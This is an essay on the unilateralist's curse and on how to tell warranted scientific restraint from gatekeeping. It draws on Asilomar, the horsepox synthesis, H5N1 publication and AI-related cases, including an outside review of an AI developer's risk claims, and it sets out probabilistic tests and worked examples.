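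They also conceded that the people who had seen no risk at all now appeared to have been right. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how James Watson, who signed the letter, had already begun to regret supporting the pause and campaigned against legal regulation. But the organizers had very little data in 1974, and the pause lasted only about seven months. It was reasonable to delay a few types of experiment for that long to find out more, even though the danger turned out to be small.

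The more serious criticism concerns who decided. Cobb writes that Berg appears to have chosen most of the participants himself. One organizer, Sydney Brenner, later said the graduate students had all been very quiet. The activist group Science for the People sent a document, which Brenner claimed most people read and threw away. No member attended, though not simply because they were excluded. One said that a lone left-wing speaker among 150 people would have been "a set-up".

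The organizers also controlled the agenda. They left out ethics deliberately, according to Berg and Singer, partly for lack of time and partly because human genetic engineering still seemed remote. They also ruled out discussion of biological weapons, although one working group thought that military use might be the greatest danger. Cobb notes that the Soviet Union had already started a weapons programme using recombinant DNA. A statement from Asilomar would probably not have stopped that programme, but leaving the subject out limited the meeting to risks that its participants could manage in their own laboratories.

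Biologists had something to gain from visible restraint. Alexander Capron, one of the few lawyers present, recalled that the lawyers had warned the biologists that if they did not take the lead, less well-informed and less sympathetic people would (Michigan Public, 2025). Berg and Singer list avoiding restrictive national legislation among the benefits. Hurlbut (2025) sees this as the problem, arguing in *Taking responsibility* that self-regulation may win scientists autonomy in the short run but has ultimately bred distrust.

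Some of the letter's signers also had money at stake. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, points out that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the pause, and that Berg knew of the effort. The inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had both signed the letter. Janet Mertz, the graduate student who was to have carried out Berg's abandoned experiment, gained much less. Another student in the same laboratory went on to do a similar experiment with Cohen and Boyer, using different genes. Szilard had worried about this kind of harm to junior researchers.

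None of this proves that the organizers called for a pause to protect their position. They stopped work they wanted to do, and rules made by outsiders might have been better or worse. After Asilomar, the public in the Boston area took part in making local rules, and *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) finds that these rules helped the biotechnology industry to operate. Biologists therefore had less to fear from outside regulation than some believed.

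A much wider range of people were invited to Asilomar in 2025 than in 1975. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes 300 participants from 25 countries, including artists, social scientists and Indigenous organizations. They produced 27 "entreaties", each needing support from only 10% of voters. The scientists of 1975 had promised to limit their own work, and the NIH could turn that promise into rules. The entreaties are non-binding requests for other people to act, so a regulator has much less to adopt. However, the later meeting covered five broad subjects instead of one urgent hazard, which would have made agreement harder for any group.

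### Horsepox

The last case concerns smallpox, which a worldwide vaccination campaign had wiped out by 1980. In 2016 David Evans's team at the University of Alberta made a related virus, horsepox, from DNA it had ordered by mail. The company Tonix paid for the work and hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018). Critics feared that a published account would make it easier for someone to recreate smallpox itself.

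The team had time to hear these objections. In August 2017, Defense One's *It's Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* called for a better system for keeping hazardous information out of journals. PLOS ONE published the paper in January 2018, after two leading journals had turned it down. The curse can affect journals as well as scientists. If each journal would reject a harmful paper 80% of the time, an author who can try three of them has a 49% chance of getting it published. But editors also reject papers for reasons other than danger.

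Gregory Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether synthesizing horsepox was a case of the unilateralist's curse. (He is not the Lewis who led the laboratory experiments on the curse.) He worried that the consequences could in theory be unconscionable if just one scientist in a hundred pursued research that everyone ought to leave alone. As with LessWrong's launch codes, if each of a hundred people had a 1% chance of going ahead, it is likely that at least one would.

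The case fits the model in two important ways: one team could act without anyone's agreement, and nobody can withdraw a method once it is published. It is less clear that the other capable scientists had considered the idea and rejected it. The work took about six months and $100,000, and most virologists had no company offering to pay for a horsepox vaccine, so their earlier inaction is weak evidence that the work was harmful. The 2017 objections are better evidence because they came from people who had thought about this project.

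In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018), Noyce and Evans defended their synthesis of horsepox virus. They saw no consensus on whether the world needed another smallpox vaccine, thought it reasonable to explore the options, and said that making the virus themselves gave them commercial freedom to operate. In *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, Koblentz judged that the vaccine had a weak scientific basis and an even weaker business case. If he is right, even a small risk would have outweighed the likely benefit.

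Another defence is that the experiment revealed little. *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus* says it demonstrated abilities that scientists already assumed existed and that no policy could now remove. But people who assume that something is possible may still hesitate to try it, and a successful example gives them confidence. The critics' warnings also did harm. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) points out that press coverage explained the work's implications and so spread the hazardous information further. Both papers instead seek protection by making misuse harder, and the second recommends better screening of DNA orders.

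The charge of gatekeeping is weakest in this case. The critics had no obvious financial interest in silence, although it might have spared existing vaccine makers a competitor. Tonix did have a financial interest in going ahead. However, the critics' request had no natural end date, because a dangerous method stays dangerous until defences improve. The team reportedly satisfied its national regulators, but people in other countries could also have been harmed. Most of the public argument came after the experiment, when abandoning the project would have achieved much less. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019) recommends trying to anticipate such hazards before the work begins.

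Objections also faded quickly. In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had synthesized another relative of smallpox, and *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (Koblentz, 2020) reports that hardly anyone seemed to notice. Critics may have thought a second demonstration added little danger, or they may have given up.

### What the four cases can and cannot show

| Case | Who could act | Who had a private interest in restraint | End date and means of challenge | Result |
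|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Two laboratories, soon several more | Columbia, which had a faster rival | No date; argument among physicists | Paris published |
| *The Progressive*, 1979 | Anyone who could piece together public sources | Governments that had the bomb | No fixed date; the courts | Others published, then the magazine did |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Laboratories with the technique | Biologists who wanted to avoid legislation | Until the hazards were assessed; a meeting of mostly invited scientists | Everyone paused, then resumed under rules |
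| Horsepox, 2018 | Skilled laboratories with about $100,000 | Perhaps existing vaccine makers | No date; national regulators and public debate | The team published |

In every case, someone may have had a private interest in restraint, even when the danger was real. Such an interest is therefore a reason to check a warning, but it doesn't prove that the warning is false.

The absence of a disaster is easy to misread, because it may mean that restraint worked or that it was unnecessary. Suppose that in 1974 recombinant DNA was equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. If it was dangerous, assume that careful work would have avoided a disaster 90% of the time and careless work 10% of the time. A period without a disaster under strict rules would lower the probability of danger only from 50% to 47%. If scientists then relaxed the rules and there was still no disaster, the probability would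 fall to about 8%.

Asilomar is informative because officials later loosened the restrictions, and the experiments that followed tested whether the restrictions had been necessary. Those experiments provide evidence about accidents in the kinds of work that officials deregulated, but little about experiments that stayed under strict rules and none about deliberate misuse.

The absence of an attack since the horsepox paper is much weaker evidence that publishing it was safe. If publication had created a 1% chance of an attack each year, there would still be a 92% chance of eight years passing without one. That risk would be far too high for a disease as deadly as smallpox, yet the record would look almost the same as if the paper were harmless.

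Nobody can tell from these cases, or from Hornbein's list of heroic dissenters, how often restraint is wise. The cases are famous because somebody objected, sued or organized a conference. Scientists usually leave no record when they quietly drop a dangerous idea, or when a needless warning leads them to drop a valuable one.

The secrecy of 1940 looks wise partly because of luck, since German scientists made a measurement error that no one in New York could have predicted. Without that error, Fermi's silence would have achieved much less, although the reasons for it would have been just as good.

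## Tests for telling restraint from gatekeeping

Columbia University stood to gain from secrecy about fission in 1939, yet Szilard's warning was right. A private interest weakens a warning as evidence of harm, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of safety.

Suppose good and harmful projects are equally common. An adviser with nothing at stake objects to 80% of the harmful ones and 20% of the good ones, so if this adviser objects, the odds are 4 to 1 that the project is harmful. An adviser who fears competition objects to 90% of the harmful ones and 60% of the good ones, so if this adviser objects, the odds are only 1.5 to 1. An objection would count in a project's favour only if the adviser objected to good projects more often than to harmful ones. A rival who fears only strong competitors might do so, but we would need evidence of how that rival has treated other projects to show it.

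Biologists have argued for decades about when to hold back research that could help someone make a weapon. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) reports that the field still had no agreed standard for weighing that risk against the benefits of openness. The questions below draw on that debate, the assumptions of the unilateralist's curse, and the disputes in AI, cryptography and physics.

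1. Does the person asking for restraint name a specific harm?
2. Has anyone counted the cost of not acting?
3. Do the model's assumptions hold?
4. Did someone fix the peer group before knowing its answer?
5. Did people form their opinions independently?
6. Would the person asking accept the same rule for their own projects?
7. Does the request have an end date, a route of appeal and a judge without a stake?

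Each question can mislead, so one bad answer doesn't prove gatekeeping.

### The harm and the cost of avoiding it

Someone who hears about a specific harm can check the claim, and may be able to show that the information is already public. The policy applicants who heard only about unspecified risks could not do either.

Gregory Lewis and colleagues suggest being specific about information hazards in biology by asking how much the information adds to what is already widely available, whether it supplies the piece that a malicious person would find hardest to discover, and who might misuse it. Publishing a simple method gives little help to a government laboratory, which could probably rediscover it, but could help many less skilled people.

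Lewis and colleagues apply this reasoning to mousepox, a relative of smallpox that infects mice. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that adding one gene to the virus let it kill vaccinated mice. The worst outcome would be a vaccine-resistant smallpox that threatened civilization, so Lewis and colleagues think the reasons for publishing such a result may have to be stronger than usual.

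A vivid story of disaster is easy to invent, and an experienced person may sense a problem before they can explain it. A vague warning is therefore a reason to ask more questions. If the answers stay vague, the warning should count as one person's hunch.

Restraint can also do harm. The Australian government thought publishing the mousepox result was safer partly because another group might otherwise add a similar gene to a contagious virus without realizing the danger. In 2013, researchers who reported a new type of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because, they said, no antitoxin existed for it. This also limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples, their results contradicted the claims that the toxin was so different from known types and that existing antitoxins did not work. A commentary quoted by Lewis and colleagues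 states that "it is unethical to impede research competitors for personal, professional, or commercial motives".

People who want to act can exaggerate what would be lost by waiting as easily as their opponents can exaggerate the harm of acting. A six-month delay loses only what the project would have achieved in those six months, which may be worth much less than the whole project.

### The people whose opinions count

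The unilateralist's curse is an argument based on how many people held back from a project. It fails if those people couldn't have undertaken the project, wanted something different, or kept quiet to protect their jobs. Even then, the project can still be harmful.

Anyone who chooses the peer group after hearing people's opinions can get almost any answer, as the possible juries for Ellsberg's leak showed. Listing the peers before asking for their opinions prevents this, but it doesn't guarantee a good group. A list of people able to found an AI lab will be full of enthusiasts even if someone writes it in advance. Adding someone later can also be justified if the original list left out an obvious expert.

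Finding out whether opinions are independent requires asking what each person thought before hearing from the others, and why. People who agree after a discussion may have been persuaded by a good argument rather than copied one another. A group that records first opinions before the discussion has evidence from both the independent opinions and the arguments.

### The person asking for restraint

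One test is whether a funder that tells newcomers to seek consensus sought it for its own riskiest grant. If it did not, it should explain what was different. Sometimes it can, because the unilateralist's curse arises only when more than one party could make the same grant. Even if it cannot, it may still be right about the newcomer's project.

Requests without an end date tend to become permanent, and a judge with a stake may not notice when the reasons have lapsed. A dispute over bird flu research tested whether a public body could be better at revisiting its requests. In late 2011 the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review two papers on H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. The researchers had altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. In December the board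 recommended publishing the conclusions without the methods. After the researchers revised the papers, the board recommended in March 2012 that both be published in full, one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6.

The board had come to see the work as less dangerous than it first seemed. One of its members, Ken Berns, also told *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international system for sending the missing details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. *Nature*'s editor, Philip Campbell, asked the National Academies who would hold the withheld data and decide who could see it. A request to restrict information therefore also needs someone to administer the restriction.

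In *H5N1*, Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge, proposed replacing the board with an independent commission with its own staff and budget. She wanted to limit the role of the agency that had paid for the research, because an agency has an interest in publicizing work it considered worth funding. In this case the agency's interest favoured publication, so a reviewer without a stake protects the public as well as researchers. She left open whether the commission's advice should bind funding agencies and whether anyone could appeal to a cabinet officer.

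An end date for withholding information works badly for some hazards. A method for making a virus, unlike a repaired software flaw, may be just as dangerous in ten years. For such hazards, the date should trigger a new review, with no promise of release. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* also recommends withholding or delaying only the specific methods whose foreseeable harm outweighs the benefit of immediate disclosure, which leaves less to appeal against.

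### Advice to advocates for digital minds

*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* applies the model to groups that want to protect AI systems that may merit moral concern. In its example, ten such organizations each have a 90% chance of judging a difficult plan correctly. AI companies announce a new design that is much more likely to produce such systems, and each organization considers making digital minds an issue in national politics. Waiting until the science is further along would probably lead to better policies, but they might come too late to prevent widespread mistreatment. Waiting is the right choice in the example, and nine organizations see this, but the tenth starts a political campaign.

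The essay lists six conditions for the curse. Five match the original model: shared goals, the power to act alone, fallible judgement, independent decisions, and action that becomes too likely as the group grows. The sixth is that the act matters a great deal for the shared goals. The author thinks digital minds advocates come close enough to meeting all six, and expects the danger to grow as the field does.

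The chance that all ten organizations avoid the mistake is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The author supposes that each could reduce its error rate from 10% to 7% by looking for flaws in its own reasoning, and to 3% by also inviting other organizations to look. The chance of avoiding the mistake would then rise to 74%. If the organizations only checked their own reasoning, it would rise to 48%, so most of the gain comes from inviting others to look.

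Another version of the example, in which a campaign needs two organizations to start it, is meant to show that a similar curse can affect small alliances. But by the same arithmetic, the chance of avoiding the mistake is again about 74%, without any extra checking. A rule that nobody starts a campaign without a partner would therefore do as much good as all the checking, provided the partner makes up its own mind.

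The other proposed checks include asking fellow advocates, deciding by vote, and setting a higher bar when consultation is impossible. Organizations can also bargain. If one wants to start an AI rights movement and another wants to lobby Congress, and both think the two campaigns together would be worse than patient technical work, they can agree to drop both. Asking what a plan is worth if nobody else would carry it out is especially useful for judging timing, because a group ready to move long before the others has reason to suspect it is too early.

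| Test | How the advice does |
|---|---|
| Specific harm | It names one, a lasting backlash against advocates, but cites no past campaign that caused one |
| Cost of not acting | It mentions mistreatment that better policies would come too late to prevent, without estimating it |
| Model's assumptions | They mostly hold, but people outside the field can act too |
| Peer group | It counts fellow advocates, whatever they think of a given plan |
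| Independence | The example assumes it, while real groups already coordinate somewhat |
| Same rule for all | It applies to every advocate |
| End date, appeal and judge | It sets no date and names no judge, but nobody has the power to enforce it |

If the nine organizations had all copied one adviser who was also right 90% of the time, the odds that they were right would be even, instead of about 43 million to 1 for separate judgements.

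The advocates also can't keep the subject out of politics by themselves. *Why digital minds could be a big deal*, on the same blog, suggests that politicians could link it to disputes such as immigration, or that a single incident could bring it into national politics. If there is a 50% chance that outsiders will politicize the subject anyway, the 74% chance of keeping it out falls to 37%. This reduces the value of restraint and makes it more useful to prepare for the debate.

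The advice is sound when an organization applies it to its own plans. Someone who used it to stop another group's campaign would also need evidence that the campaign would cause a backlash and some idea of when waiting should end, because the advice provides neither.

### A newcomer and the largest funder

In an invented case, a newcomer wants to start an organization that briefs legislators on AI safety. An adviser at the field's largest funder tells her privately that the organization would do more harm than good, but doesn't say how. Four experienced people agree, but all of them have already heard the adviser's opinion and are only repeating it.

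Assume that good and harmful projects of this kind are equally common and matter equally, and that the newcomer and the adviser each judge correctly 75% of the time. Their opinions cancel out and the other four add nothing, so the project is as likely to be good as harmful. She has no reason to give up, but she shouldn't launch yet, because the expected benefit is no greater than the expected harm. She should ask what the harm is and consult somebody who hasn't heard the adviser's view.

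Each row below changes one fact and leaves the rest of the story alone.

| Fact changed | Odds | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| The four people judged separately, each with a 75% chance of being right | 81 to 1 that it is harmful | Drop or redesign the plan |
| The adviser and the others said only that the project was not a priority | 3 to 1 that it is good | Look for money elsewhere |
| The adviser runs a competing project, and objects to 50% of good plans and 75% of harmful ones | 2 to 1 that it is good | Ask one independent person and follow the answer |
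| The possible harm is ten times the possible benefit | Even | Stop, unless she finds strong new evidence |
| The possible benefit is three times the possible harm, and legislators vote next month | Even | Go ahead |
| She can run a small trial that would reveal any harm early | Even | Run the trial |

The verdict in the first row can reverse depending on which peers are counted. Suppose the adviser consulted ten people separately but mentioned only the four who objected. The six who approved outnumber them by two, so the odds become 9 to 1 that the project is good. She should therefore ask how many people the adviser consulted and how the adviser chose them.

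If the adviser tells her what the harm is, she may be able to avoid it. Perhaps legislators' staff have complained about inaccurate briefings from another new group and are close to refusing all such meetings. She could have specialists check her material, or join an organization that the staff already trust. The adviser's objection would then have improved the project without stopping it.

A funder can be gatekeeping even if the project it opposes is bad. If it only advises the person proposing the project in private, she remains free to disagree. If it also asks other donors to refuse her and gives them no reason they can check, its opinion works as a veto. Gatekeeping is more likely if the funder would support the same plan from a former colleague, unless the colleague has experience that reduces the harm. It is less likely if the funder agrees to let an outsider reconsider the plan in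 six months.

### When the reasons have to stay secret

The hardest objection to these tests is that a person with a real secret will do badly on them. Suppose the newcomer instead plans to publish evaluations of whether AI models can help design a pathogen, and the adviser knows that one of them would show people how to design one. Explaining the harm in public would spread that information. But an adviser who had no such knowledge and only wanted her to stop could give the same reason for not explaining, and outsiders could not tell the two advisers apart.

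The adviser could explain the danger to her in confidence. She has already thought of the tests, so this may add little risk, but it isn't suitable if the funder has good reason to distrust her or if the missing detail is the most dangerous part. In those cases, independent people could hear the reasons privately and publish their verdict without them. They could also say what evidence they saw, whether any of them disagreed, and when they would review the case again.

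AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine confidential evidence. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, published one such assessment, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had claimed a very low risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable one, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The claim relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and Anthropic gave METR the survey's questions and other unpublished material.

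METR agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. One survey question asked whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and the lowest possible answer was a chance below 50%, which is far from "very low". Five employees at first gave a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR, an outside organization, publicly contradicted this using evidence that the public could not see. It had learned that one of the five had never directly said the model fell short, and it expected Anthropic to correct the claim.

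The arrangement had serious limits. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review or veto its publication. Anthropic removed nothing and let METR say throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if it had not been published. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it depends on AI companies for access to their models, which could discourage it from being too critical. It also received only summaries of the conversations with the five employees.

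METR checked a company's claim that its own model was safe, whereas the newcomer needs someone to check a claim that her project is dangerous. The same procedure could work, but the funder should not choose the reviewers or hold a veto over what they publish. Each side could name one reviewer, and those two could choose a third. In a small field where most experts depend on the same funder, the third might have to come from outside the field. The reviewers would also need a short deadline, because the newcomer would have to wait for their verdict, and an endless review would have the same effect as a refusal.

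Secrecy can damage the reviewers' standing. According to Ehrlich, the closed meetings on bird flu led to leaks, false reports and criticism from people who had not read the papers, and board members could not reply without breaking confidentiality. Publishing the 12–6 vote at least showed outsiders that the experts were divided, without revealing how to alter the virus.

A full review of every small grant would cost too much, but a funder could let an independent person examine a random sample of the cases in which it cited secret dangers. If a funder cited secret dangers in 20 cases in a year and 5 of the claims were baseless, a random check of 5 cases would have an 81% chance of finding at least one baseless claim. That would discourage a funder from inventing dangers, but it would do little for an applicant whose case nobody checked.
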